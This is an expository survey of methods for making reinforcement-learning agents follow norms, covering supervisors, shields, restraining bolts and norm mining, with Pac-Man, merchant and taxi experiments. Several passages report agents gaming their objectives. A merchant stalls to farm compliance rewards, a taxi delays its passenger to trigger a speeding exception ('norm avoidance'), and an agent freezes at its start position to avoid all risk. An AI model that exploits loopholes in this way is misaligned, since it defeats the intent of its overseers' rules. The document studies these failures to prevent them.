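Unlike the programs of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, a *normative supervisor* does not need the probability of every outcome, because it works while the agent is running and checks only the actions available at that moment. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced it in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) as an addition to an agent that has already learned its task. Their agent uses *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each state. On its own, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. With the supervisor attached, each step works as follows:

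1. The agent sends the supervisor its current state and a list of the actions it could take.
2. The supervisor translates the state into facts and the norm base into rules, which together form a theory in defeasible deontic logic.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives the obligations and prohibitions that follow from the theory.
4. The supervisor removes every forbidden action from the list.
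5. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate from those that remain.

If the policy's first choice breaks no norm, the supervisor has no effect. When every available action would break a norm, the supervisor saves a report of the state, which the designer can examine later.

### Vegan Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. The agent moves through a maze with 97 food pellets, each worth 10 points, and gets another 500 points for eating them all. It loses one point per step. Two ghosts wander at random, and Pac-Man normally loses the game if it runs into one. But if it eats one of two "power pellets", the ghosts become scared for a while, and it can then eat them for 200 points each. An agent trained to get a high score therefore learns to eat ghosts. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018)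 had already used a ban on eating ghosts to test compliance. Neufeld and colleagues call the game with this ban "vegan" Pac-Man.

The norm is about eating, but the agent's only actions are to go north, south, east or west, or to stop. Constitutive norms have to connect the two. Suppose that Pac-Man is in cell (2, 3) and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, in (2, 5). If they move towards each other, they will meet in (2, 4), and Pac-Man will eat the ghost. The theory for this state includes three rules, the last two of which produce obligations:

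- r1: Pac-Man at (2, 3), ghost at (2, 5) → ghost in range to the north
- r2: ⇒ ¬eat (Pac-Man ought not to eat the ghost)
- r3: ghost scared, ghost in range to the north, O¬eat ⇒ ¬north

Rule r1 implies that the ghost is in range to the north. Rule r2 has no conditions, so it always yields O¬eat. All the conditions of r3 therefore hold, so SPINdle derives O¬north, and the supervisor removes "north" from the list. The ghost might turn away, but Neufeld and colleagues chose to treat any move that could result in eating a ghost as a violation.

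Rule r3 represents the constitutive norm that moving north counts as eating the ghost. If the norm were written in the obvious way, as "north → eat", SPINdle could not derive a prohibition on moving north, because the logic does not support inference from a forbidden result back to the action that produces it. The designer has to write that backward step as a rule. In the 2023 dissertation, Neufeld shows that the same technique fails for positive obligations. If two actions would each count as fulfilling an obligation, a rule like r3 makes both obligatory, although the agent can perform only one at a time.

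Neufeld's alternative method tests each available action by assuming that the agent performs it and checking whether any obligation would remain unfulfilled. This method allows constitutive norms to be written in their obvious form and can handle more norm bases. However, it runs the prover once for every available action, while the original method usually needs only one run per step.

Designers can also link constitutive norms in a chain. In one version of the game, the only regulative norm is that Pac-Man ought to be benevolent. Eating a ghost counts as eating a person, which counts as not being benevolent. Pac-Man behaves as it does under the vegan norm, but an inspector can now trace the ban on moving north back to the duty of benevolence.

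### The lesser-evil score

Sometimes Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side, and whatever it does might result in eating one. The supervisor then has to identify the least bad action. For each action a, it adds O(a) to the theory as if the action were obligatory, and runs the prover again. This added fact defeats any defeasible rule that forbids the action. The supervisor uses the prover's log to calculate a score:

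score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

The supervisor ignores rules whose conditions do not hold. It passes the highest-scoring actions to the policy, which picks the one with the highest estimated reward. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts among the commands of the Vedas. Under his principle, one should prefer the command that conflicts with the fewest others.

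The score also allows the supervisor to apply contrary-to-duty obligations. In a state recorded during one of the tests, one scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man and the other was just around a corner to the northwest. Under the vegan norm alone, the supervisor rated going east, going west and stopping as equally bad. Neufeld and colleagues then added a rule with the same structure as Forrester's gentle murder:

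- ctd: eat ⇒ stop (if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it ought to do so while standing still)

Going east or west would now break two norms, the ban on eating ghosts and the new rule. Stopping would break only the ban, so the supervisor recommends stopping but still reports the violation. Neufeld and colleagues demonstrate the new rule only in this state and do not measure its effect over whole games.

The score has a weakness: it counts rules regardless of how serious they are. Neufeld uses this in a version that treats blue ghosts as more important than orange ones, adding an extra rule against eating blue ghosts so that eating one breaks two rules. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate about 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones. A designer can therefore easily prioritize a rule by repeating it, but could also do so by accident by stating the same norm twice in different words. When a care robot has to break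 some norm, two rules about noise at night could outweigh one rule about fetching help.

### Results over 1,000 games

Neufeld and colleagues trained two policies on 250 games each. The "hungry" policy learned to tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones and to eat the scared ones. The "safe" policy could not tell them apart, so it learned to avoid all ghosts. Each row of the table gives the results of 1,000 test games. The vegetarian norm base forbids eating the blue ghost but no other.

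| Policy | Norm base | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hungry | Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Safe | None | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Safe | Vegan | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

With the vegan norm base, the hungry agent ate almost no ghosts and still won about 91% of its games. Its average score fell by 398 points, about 340 of which it would have earned by eating ghosts. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to derive its conclusions on an ordinary laptop, and the theory rarely contained more than 50 rules. Finding a lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds on average but was seldom necessary. Neufeld and colleagues warn that the delay could matter for agents that must process large amounts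 of data quickly.

Training alone can achieve similar compliance in this game. Without a supervisor, the safe policy ate 0.067 ghosts per game, compared with 0.043 for the supervised hungry policy, and their average scores were almost identical. The 2018 approach, which also relies on learning, averaged 0.03 ghosts and 1,269 points over 100 games. The supervisor's advantage is that its norms are easy to change. To make the vegan agent vegetarian, Neufeld and colleagues only had to remove the rule about orange ghosts, and the same policy then ate orange ghosts but no blue ones.

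The violation reports helped explain why Pac-Man still ate some ghosts under the vegan norm. In nearly every case, scared ghosts had blocked both of Pac-Man's exits. The only exception in 2,000 games was a dead end with one ghost at the entrance. Neufeld and colleagues proved that, in this maze, the vegan norm leaves no compliant action only in these two kinds of situation.

The reports cannot explain a harm that the supervisor does not recognise as a violation. In an earlier test of the vegetarian norm base, Pac-Man ate a blue ghost in one of 100 games, and the supervisor recorded no violation. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same time. The ghost was not yet scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so the ban on moving there did not apply. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule against entering a power pellet's cell when a ghost was near, and Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts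 in the next 100 games. But in the later tests, a better-trained agent ate none even without this rule.

### Why the supervised agent can fail at its task

The supervisor did much worse with two norm bases that were meant to prevent violations in advance. The "cautious" one forbade Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. Pac-Man does not need these pellets to win, but it won only 13.9% of its games, with an average score of 28. The "over-cautious" one forbade whole regions around the power pellets. These regions also contained ordinary food, so winning was impossible. Pac-Man ate no ghosts under either norm base.

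The over-cautious norms conflict with the agent's goal, and the supervisor always gives norms priority. The failure under the cautious norms is more revealing, because an agent could obey them and still win. Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons for this failure. The forbidden cells act as extra walls, creating new places where ghosts can trap Pac-Man. The policy also does not account for the supervisor's filtering. Pac-Man learned its estimates in a maze where it could enter every cell, so the policy may keep selecting moves into a forbidden one. If the policy ranks stopping second, Pac-Man stays where it is until the ghosts' movements change the ranking or a ghost eats it.

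A smaller maze caused the same kind of trouble, even with the simple vegan norm. In Neufeld's test of a miniature version of the game with one ghost, the agent won 68.5% of its games without the supervisor. With the supervisor, it ate no ghosts but won only 46.6%, and its average score fell from 442 to 25. Neufeld suggests this is probably because a small maze has few safe places, so blocking the agent's best move is more often fatal.

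The other weakness is that the supervisor looks only one step ahead. It forbids a move that could result in eating a ghost immediately, but not a move into a corridor where eating one will soon be unavoidable. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car whose planned route includes a private road. The supervisor detects the problem only when the car reaches the road, and makes it turn back. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must either enter the private road or illegally drive the wrong way. A planner given both rules from the start could have chosen another route.

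Neufeld and colleagues also tried a norm base that lifted the ban for the rest of the game after the first violation. The supervisor stored the violation as a permanent fact, which triggered a defeater that blocked the ban:

- nothing: violated ⇝ eat

Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts. Eating 55 of them violated the ban, and eating the other 42 was permitted. In another version, a violation lifted the ban only for ghosts of the colour Pac-Man had just eaten, and he ate 68 ghosts with 57 violations.

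The increase in permitted ghosts is what these norms allow, but Neufeld and colleagues were also struck by the number of violations. Under the ordinary vegan norm, Pac-Man had eaten only 43 ghosts. They suggest that the extra rewards changed the learned policy, leading Pac-Man into more situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. This explanation requires the policy to have learned from games in which the ban was lifted. With numbers this small, the difference between 43 and 55 could also be due to chance. They still recommend involving the supervisor in learning, for example by withholding rewards that come from violations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives the supervisor a role in training.

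### Comparison with shielding

A shield can also remove actions from an agent's list before the policy chooses, but it accounts for what could happen later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds a shield from a formula in *temporal logic*, which has operators such as "always" and "next", and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to the agent's actions. A program treats the two as a game in which the environment wins if the formula is violated. It finds every state from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, and the shield allows only actions certain to keep the agent in those states.

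One example is a shield for a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. When the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second, and the outflow may be zero. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, since up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close again.

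A supervisor that looked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, because the level could not exceed 99 by the next second. It would then have to either close the valve too early or risk an overflow. A designer could add a rule against opening the valve above 93 litres, but would have to work out that number by hand. Neufeld and colleagues similarly worked out by hand which parts of the maze to mark as dangerous.

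Shields can also operate during training, so the agent learns what it can achieve with the shield in place. In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and in most cases learned faster. A shielded simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

A shield requires a model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the main downside of their approach. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, the shield would no longer guarantee that the tank never overflows. The normative supervisor, by contrast, needs only the agent's current observations and some basic knowledge of how the environment works. Pac-Man is simple enough for either method. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) used a model checker to compute shields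 meant to keep a similar Pac-Man agent away from the ghosts.

Neufeld and colleagues also argued in 2022 that their supervisor could adapt to new norms during operation, whereas a shield was fixed in advance. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) has since narrowed this difference with a method that computes a separate shield for each requirement that might arise, then combines the relevant ones while the agent is operating. In tests on a simulated robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, preparing the shields took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. But the designer must list every possible requirement beforehand, and the combined shield enforces all the active ones, with no exceptions or priorities.

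Contrary-to-duty obligations are harder for shields. A temporal-logic formula separates acceptable histories from unacceptable ones. Once an agent has broken "never enter a dangerous area", its history is unacceptable whatever it does next, so the formula can no longer guide it. Neufeld illustrates this with a game in which a merchant collects wood and ore but cannot reach them without passing through at least one dangerous area. The merchant ought to avoid dangerous areas, but if it is in one, it ought to negotiate with the bandits by giving up its goods.

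Neufeld translated these norms into temporal logic in two ways. With both norms included, the merchant could never leave the area around its home. With only the duty to negotiate, it could leave, but its best route went through a second dangerous area that it could have avoided. The supervisor, using the method that tests each action in turn, produced the intended behaviour. The merchant entered the first dangerous area because it had no alternative, gave up its goods when the bandits attacked, and took the safe route around the second.

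## Can an agent learn to follow norms instead of being corrected?

A supervisor that only filters actions cannot teach an agent to plan ahead. The Pac-Man agent kept entering corridors where eating a ghost would soon be unavoidable, because its training had not penalized going there. The alternative is to train the agent to comply with the norms as well.

### A second objective

Neufeld proposed *norm-guided reinforcement learning* in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*. During training, the theorem prover checks each action the agent takes. If the norm base forbids the action, the agent receives a punishment of −1. Otherwise, it receives 0. The agent keeps this signal separate from its ordinary reward, so it learns two estimates for every action in every state, one of future reward and one of future punishment.

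It then chooses *lexicographically*, the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. It keeps the actions with the least expected punishment and, among those, picks the one with the highest expected reward. The size of the punishment makes no difference, because doubling it doubles the expected punishment of every policy and leaves their order unchanged. Neufeld also tried adding the two estimates with a suitable weight, and in a small maze both methods learned the same policy.

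That maze was the miniature Pac-Man game in which the supervisor had performed so badly. Neufeld trained each agent on 9,000 games and tested it on 1,000.

| Trained on | Supervisor attached | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Reward and norms | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Reward and norms | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

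Training on the norms fixed the poor play, but Pac-Man still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Combining this training with the supervisor gave the best results. The agent learned to stay out of most situations where the supervisor would have to intervene, and the supervisor caught nearly all the remaining violations.

### Counting violations

A punishment that is the same for every violation cannot handle contrary-to-duty obligations. The merchant from the previous section ought to avoid dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it in one, it ought to negotiate by giving up its goods. Once it is in a dangerous area, every action brings the same −1, and fighting is more profitable than negotiating, so a merchant trained this way fights.

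Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, adds a count of the norms that each action breaks. The agent now chooses in three steps:

1. Keep the actions with the least expected punishment over the whole future.
2. From these, keep the actions that break the fewest norms now.
3. From these, pick the action with the highest expected reward.

Fighting breaks two norms and negotiating breaks one, so the merchant gives up its goods. It then takes the safe route around the second dangerous area.

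The order of the first two steps matters. Neufeld tested the merchant on a map where avoiding the second dangerous area would force it through two more. The merchant chose to enter the second area because one violation now was better than two later. A supervisor that looked only one step ahead would have steered it away.

However, the first step counts the moments when the agent violates any norm, regardless of how many it breaks at each one. An agent that had to choose between breaking five norms at once and breaking one norm on two occasions would therefore normally break all five at once.

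Running a theorem prover at every step of training is slow. Neufeld therefore ran the prover in advance on every combination of relevant facts and actions and stored the number of violations in a table. Building the table took about half a second and reduced training time by 99.5%. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact, so 20 facts would give more than a million.

Training an agent on the norms also loses some of the transparency and ease of editing that written norms were meant to provide. Neufeld suggests running the supervisor again whenever the agent breaks a norm, to report what happened.

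### Why temporal logic cannot state an obligation

Temporal logic can express a deadline such as "reach the market before sunset", which the supervisor's defeasible deontic logic cannot. Researchers already had methods for training agents to satisfy temporal formulas. If these formulas could also express obligations, the same methods could train agents to follow norms.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no temporal formula can express an obligation by being true of exactly the histories (sequences of states) that comply with it. Suppose a formula did this for "p is obligatory". Its negation would mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every history complies with it and would make the negation true. A history in which the agent does its duty would then make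 both the formula and its negation true, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes only that an agent can comply with at least one obligation.

A temporal formula can still describe compliance with a norm. For "p is obligatory when q", the formula is "always, if q, then p". It is true of exactly the histories in which nobody breaks the norm, though it does not state that anything is obligatory. A designer can include an exception by adding it to the condition.

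Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another obligation has been violated, remain a problem, because a formula that combines the merchant's two norms gives the merchant no guidance once it has entered a dangerous area. Neufeld and colleagues considered a weaker standard, which excuses a violation if the agent fulfils the obligation that the violation creates. But this standard makes the original prohibition redundant. For example, if murder is forbidden but anyone who murders must do so gently, the standard would permit gentle murder.

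### Punishing violations

The difficulty comes from combining the norms into a single requirement. In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the *restraining bolt*, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. It instead attaches a separate reward to each formula. A program translates each formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine that tracks the relevant events so far. The agent observes each automaton's state along with its own, so it can tell, for example, that it has left home and has not yet reached the market.

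*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows why rewarding compliance can backfire. In its example, the merchant starts in a dangerous area, with a rock and a tree on its way to the market. It earns 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each item it delivers. A norm forbids extracting wood, and the bolt gives the merchant a reward r for every step in which it does not break this norm.

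The merchant has three main options. It can take only the ore, take both the ore and the wood, or stay where it is and make 15 hopeless attempts to escape from the bandits, after which it loses 50 points and the game ends. With the usual discounting, in which each step reduces the value of a reward by a tenth, the options have these values:

| Option | If each compliant step earns r | If each violation costs r |
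|---|---|---|
| Take the ore only | 75.37 + 6.513r | 75.37 |
| Take the ore and the wood | 143.04 + 5.857r | 143.04 − 0.656r |
| Stay in the dangerous area | −10.29 + 7.941r | −10.29 |

In the middle column, taking only the ore is better than taking both if r, the reward for compliance, is above 103.14, and better than staying put if r is below 59.99. No value of r meets both conditions. If r is below about 73.6, the merchant does best by ignoring the norm. If r is higher, it does best by stalling, because the game lasts longer and it collects r at every step without going near a tree.

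Punishing violations removes this incentive. In the last column, staying put earns nothing, so any penalty above 103.14 makes the merchant leave the wood and go to market. Neufeld and colleagues call this version a *normative restraining bolt*. It uses a *violation specification*, a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm. For "p is obligatory when q", the formula is "at some point, q and not p". The idea comes from the Andersonian reduction, but each norm has its own violation formula instead of sharing a single flag.

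Two further changes were necessary. To encode a permission, the designer adds a reward that cancels the penalty when the exception applies. The automaton also resets after each violation, because otherwise the merchant would be punished for the rest of the game after entering one dangerous area and would have no reason to avoid the next.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on three sets of norms, training the merchant for 5,000 games on each:

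- *Pacifist*: Entering a dangerous area costs 5 points, and failing to negotiate during an attack costs 120. The merchant gave up its goods in the first area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second.
- *Environmentally friendly*: Extracting wood costs 100 points, but a merchant that has no wood gets the 100 points back. It extracted wood exactly once.
- *Early*: Failing to reach the market before sunset costs 50 points. The merchant took a shorter and less profitable route.

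The researchers found these penalties by trial and error, which becomes harder as norms begin to conflict.

### Computing penalties from a priority order

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) replaced trial and error with an algorithm. The designer ranks the norms by priority, and the algorithm finds penalties that enforce the ranking. They call the result an *ordered normative restraining bolt*.

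Each norm becomes a separate objective, with its own estimate of future violations. Before training, the algorithm works in three stages:

1. It finds every policy that would be the best one for some choice of penalties.
2. From these, it selects the policy that respects the priority order. This policy has the fewest expected violations of the highest-ranked norm, then the fewest of the next norm among the policies that remain, and so on.
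3. It finds the smallest penalties under which this policy scores higher than all the others.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under these penalties minimises violations in the stated order. However, the total it minimises discounts later violations. If each step reduces a violation's weight by a tenth, a violation ten steps away counts about a third as much as one now, so an agent might accept two violations then to avoid one immediately. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations when each run has a definite end.

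In the first test, the merchant's most important norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. It had to pass through a dangerous area to reach the market. With only the second norm, it circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the first dangerous area, avoided a second one that would have given it more resources, and arrived before sunset.

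Surprisingly, the algorithm gave the more important norm a penalty of only 15.5 and the less important one a penalty of 57.5. This can happen because the algorithm takes the merchant's ordinary rewards into account. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a trip to market earns 40 points by the safer route, which crosses one dangerous area, and 90 points by a route that crosses two. The penalty for danger must be above 50 to make the safer route better, so let it be 51. The safer trip then scores 40 − 51 = −11. Staying at home breaks only the norm about the market. Because the trip's earnings offset most of the penalty for danger, a penalty of 12 for breaking the market norm is enough to get the merchant to leave.

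The penalties therefore suit only the environment for which the algorithm computed them, and they do not measure how important the norms are. If prices in this example fell so that the safer trip earned 30 points, the trip would score −21. The merchant would then prefer to stay at home, which scores −12, and so would break its most important norm. A designer would have to recompute the penalties whenever the rewards changed.

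The second test used the pacifist norms. The algorithm computed penalties of 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to negotiate, about half the values the researchers had chosen by hand. Here the order of priority made no difference, and the merchant behaved as before.

In the third test, a norm changed during the game. Extracting wood was forbidden, with a penalty of 88.1, but after 15 steps a merchant with no wood was allowed to extract some. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, and took none after that. Because each norm has its own estimate, a designer can suspend one by setting its penalty to zero, without retraining the agent. The designer may have to repeat the third stage of the algorithm, but not the first. But the stored estimates are still based on the agent continuing to behave as it did under the old norms, so its new choices may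 not be the best available.

The first stage requires a lot of computation, because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states. Computing the two penalties in the first test took about two and a half hours on one processor core, on a machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that this heavy computation prevents experiments in more complex environments.

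### Learning from stakeholders who disagree

All these methods start from a single agreed set of norms and exceptions. Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO system combines norm-guided learning with the stakeholders' arguments used in the Jiminy advisor. Jiminy advises a machine before it acts, whereas π-NoCCHIO uses the stakeholders' models to evaluate the result of each action during training.

Suppose a self-driving taxi stops on the road to pick up a customer, which a norm forbids. The taxi company's model contains the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which defeats the norm. The law's model contains the argument that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the company's argument and puts the norm back in force. The taxi has therefore broken the norm and receives a punishment of −1. A priority order among the stakeholders can break a deadlock between arguments. If the norm's status is still undecided,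 the program records no violation, so the agent is not punished.

The taxi learns separate estimates of reward and violations, and chooses lexicographically, first minimizing violations and then maximizing reward. In Alcaraz's illustration, the estimated reward is 100 points for stopping on the road, 80 for driving to the parking space at 70 km/h, 60 for driving there at 50 km/h and 40 for driving there at 30 km/h. The first two options each break a norm, so the taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h.

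After training, the designers can remove the stakeholders' models from the taxi. This protects any private information the models contain, such as the company's business agreements. If the taxi later causes an accident, investigators can reconnect the models to find out which norms applied.

Alcaraz tested the system on a 10-by-10 grid, where a taxi had to collect a passenger and deliver them to a building. Norms prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on a laptop. In the first version, the taxi scored 77 points out of a possible 79 without breaking a norm. It lost two points because it could not tell when morning was about to end, which affected whether it was allowed to stop. In another version, which removed the cost of waiting before the passenger was on board, it scored the maximum of 140.5, again without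 breaking a norm.

Alcaraz also tested a more tolerant method, in which the agent considers every action whose expected number of violations is within a fixed margin of the minimum. With a margin of one violation, the taxi took a shortcut across the pavement.

### Norm avoidance

The taxi that scored 140.5 had found a loophole. Its norms permitted speeding in the evening with a passenger on board, because the customer would be running late by then. Since the taxi was not penalized for waiting, it delayed picking up its passenger until evening so that it could drive fast. It broke no norm, but the exception was meant to help late customers, and the taxi had caused the delay itself.

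An agent can follow the letter of a norm while defeating its purpose, for instance by deliberately bringing about an exception. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed to go out for walks. Similarly, a care robot that may disclose private information only when a patient is in danger could learn to delay a reminder until the patient is in danger and disclosure is allowed. Punishing violations more severely would not help, because the agent does not violate the norm.

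Alcaraz's definition is based on the idea that an agent should not benefit from an exception it created itself, unless it did so to reach another legitimate goal that it could not reach otherwise. Even if something outside the agent's control lifts the norm, the agent should still comply if it can do so and reach its goal.

To apply this, the agent learns how likely each action is to lead to an exception. It counts as responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. Alcaraz proposes three lexicographic methods that use this information:

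- The first method minimises violations, then failures to comply with norms that the agent itself put out of force, and only then maximises reward.
- The second adds two steps before reward. The agent tries to reach as many of its goals as possible, and then to comply even with norms that something else has put out of force.
- The third is like the second, but excuses an agent that created the exception on the way to another goal, as long as it reached that goal without violations and without making use of the exception.

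The first method should stop the taxi from waiting for evening in order to speed. But if something else lifts a norm, this method lets the agent take advantage of the exception even when it has a fully compliant route to its goal, so Alcaraz added the second. The second is too strict with someone who adopted a dog for company and now wants to walk it, since that person did create the exception. The third allows for this case, but it does not account for motives, so it could also excuse an agent that pursued the other goal only to gain the exception.

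Alcaraz designed six small, deterministic test environments to compare the methods. They vary in whether the agent or something else lifts the norm, whether there is a fully compliant route to the goal, and whether the agent has a second goal it can reach only by lifting the norm. The second and third methods also require the designer to label every state in which the agent achieves a goal, which is easy with a few states but much harder on a road.

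### Beyond small grids

Most of these experiments use *tabular* learning, in which the agent stores a separate estimate for every action in every state. This is practical for a merchant on a small map, but a car's cameras produce so many different inputs that the car would almost never encounter the same state twice. It therefore has to generalise from similar ones.

In 2022 Neufeld tried a simple form of generalisation on the full-sized Pac-Man maze, estimating rewards and violations from a weighted sum of features such as the number of ghosts nearby. After 300 training games, an agent that added its two estimates ate 0.034 ghosts per game without a supervisor, while an agent trained only on reward ate 0.043 with a supervisor. Combining norm-guided training with the supervisor reduced this to 0.021.

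The lexicographic agent failed completely because it stayed in its starting position, where it ran no risk of eating a ghost. It put compliance strictly first, so no amount of reward could justify even a small risk of a violation. Any method that chooses this way could have the same problem when an agent can never be certain of complying. Alcaraz's tolerance margin is one remedy, but somebody has to decide its size.

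*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* also reports a failure caused by the choice of features. Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. It kept avoiding both, because its features recorded how many ghosts were near but not their colour. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game and 0.02 orange ones. An agent cannot learn a norm that depends on a distinction missing from its inputs, and Neufeld warns that in complex environments, working out by hand which features the norms require may be infeasible.

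The theorem about ordered restraining bolts applies only to policies that are optimal under the computed penalties. A policy based on approximate estimates may not be optimal, in which case the theorem sets no limit on how many norms it might break. Neufeld and colleagues wrote in 2025 that extending their method to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network produces the estimates, would be a major step forward. A network can learn its own features, but that makes it harder for a designer to check whether it distinguishes the facts on which the norms depend.

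## Where do the formal norms come from?

Most of the agents described so far were given their norms in a formal language, along with a list of the facts in each situation. Somebody first has to choose the norms, for instance by deciding that a care robot should put safety above privacy, and somebody has to translate them into logic. A person or a program also has to decide from observation whether a term such as "danger" or "harm" applies. Statutes are a convenient test of translation because a legislature has already chosen the norms.

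### Translating a statute by hand

Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, read through the EU's 2024 law on AI to find out what a logic would have to express. They found:

- obligations ("shall"), prohibitions ("shall not") and permissions ("may" or "is empowered to")
- contrary-to-duty obligations
- duties that bind only certain parties, such as providers or importers
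- duties that depend on what somebody believes
- duties tied to a time, such as checks before a product goes on sale
- exceptions, for example to the ban on real-time biometric identification by police in public places
- vague terms, such as "strictly necessary"

They suggest a different kind of logic for almost every item. Since one sentence of the Act often contains several items, a formal version would also have to combine these logics.

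One of the contrary-to-duty obligations comes from two articles. Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their high-risk AI systems comply with the Act's requirements. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to consider a system non-compliant must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Let c stand for "the system complies" and a for "the provider takes corrective action". Lawniczak and Benzmüller put the case in the form of Chisholm's paradox. In Hansson's notation, their four sentences are:

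1. Oc
2. O(a|¬c)
3. O(¬a|c)
4. ¬c

In Hansson's logic, all four can be true when the best world is one where the system complies and needs no correction. Lawniczak and Benzmüller used the logic of Carmo and Jones to encode a similar example, in which the provider must inform the authorities. A prover derived the duty to inform, and a model finder confirmed that the norms were consistent.

The formulas still differ from the law. Sentence 3 is only implicit in the Act, and Lawniczak and Benzmüller acknowledge that "need not" might be a better reading than "must not". Sentence 2 also leaves out the provider's beliefs, so it gives the wrong answer in two cases. A provider with good reason to suspect a system that in fact complies has a duty under Article 20, although nobody has violated anything, and a provider with no reason to suspect a faulty system has no such duty.

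Sometimes one party violates a duty and another has to respond. The Act provides for "notified bodies", which assess whether AI systems conform to it, and "notifying authorities", which designate these bodies. If an authority concludes that a body no longer meets its requirements, Article 36 requires the authority to restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The duties are roughly O_body(m) and O_authority(w|¬m), where m means "the body meets its requirements", w means "the authority acts on the designation", and the subscripts show who has to act.

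Lawniczak and Benzmüller tried two ways of adding the parties. The first gave each type of party its own obligation operator. This worked for contrary-to-duty obligations but could not single out a narrower group, such as providers of a certain kind. The second used a general operator that takes the party as an input. It was more flexible but had trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, and the model finder found no model for it with more than one possible world. Lawniczak and Benzmüller have not yet run experiments on beliefs, time, exceptions or vagueness.

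Moral texts can require other changes to the logic. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) applies deontic operators to an action together with its purpose, because Kant's test concerns people's reasons for acting. In one formula, it is impermissible for Karli to make Jan a false promise in order to get money for travel. A machine that applied this norm to people would have to identify their purposes as well as their actions.

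Hand translation is also slow and subjective. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, report that an experienced coder can translate only four or five pages a day. They also describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. The coders agreed on the meaning of about 3% of the rules at first, and on 26% to 53% after settling on a shared vocabulary. There may be no single correct translation to compare a machine's with.

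### Inferring norms from behaviour

Many norms are not in any statute. *Norm mining* is the attempt to recover them from what people or artificial agents do and write. Alcaraz reviewed about 35 methods from the last 15 years. Some rely on observing other agents, and may count a behaviour as a norm once it has occurred often enough. Others use trial and error, queries to agents that already know the norms, or searches of databases, contracts and online discussions. One tool extracted norms from the bug reports of open-source software projects. About 73% of the items it extracted were real norms, and it found 74% of the norms in the reports.

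Prohibitions are especially hard to detect by observation. If everyone obeys one, an observer sees no violations or punishments and has to infer the norm from the absence of an action. Learning by trial and error avoids this problem, but the learner has to break several norms to discover them. Some methods also cannot tell a society's norms from one person's habits.

Alcaraz's own algorithm, ARIA, starts with a known norm and looks for its exceptions. The input is a table of past cases, each with the facts and whether somebody performed a certain action. ARIA builds a graph of arguments like those in the Jiminy advisor:

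1. Each possible fact, such as "the pedestrians were crossing legally", becomes an argument. Another argument represents the action itself.
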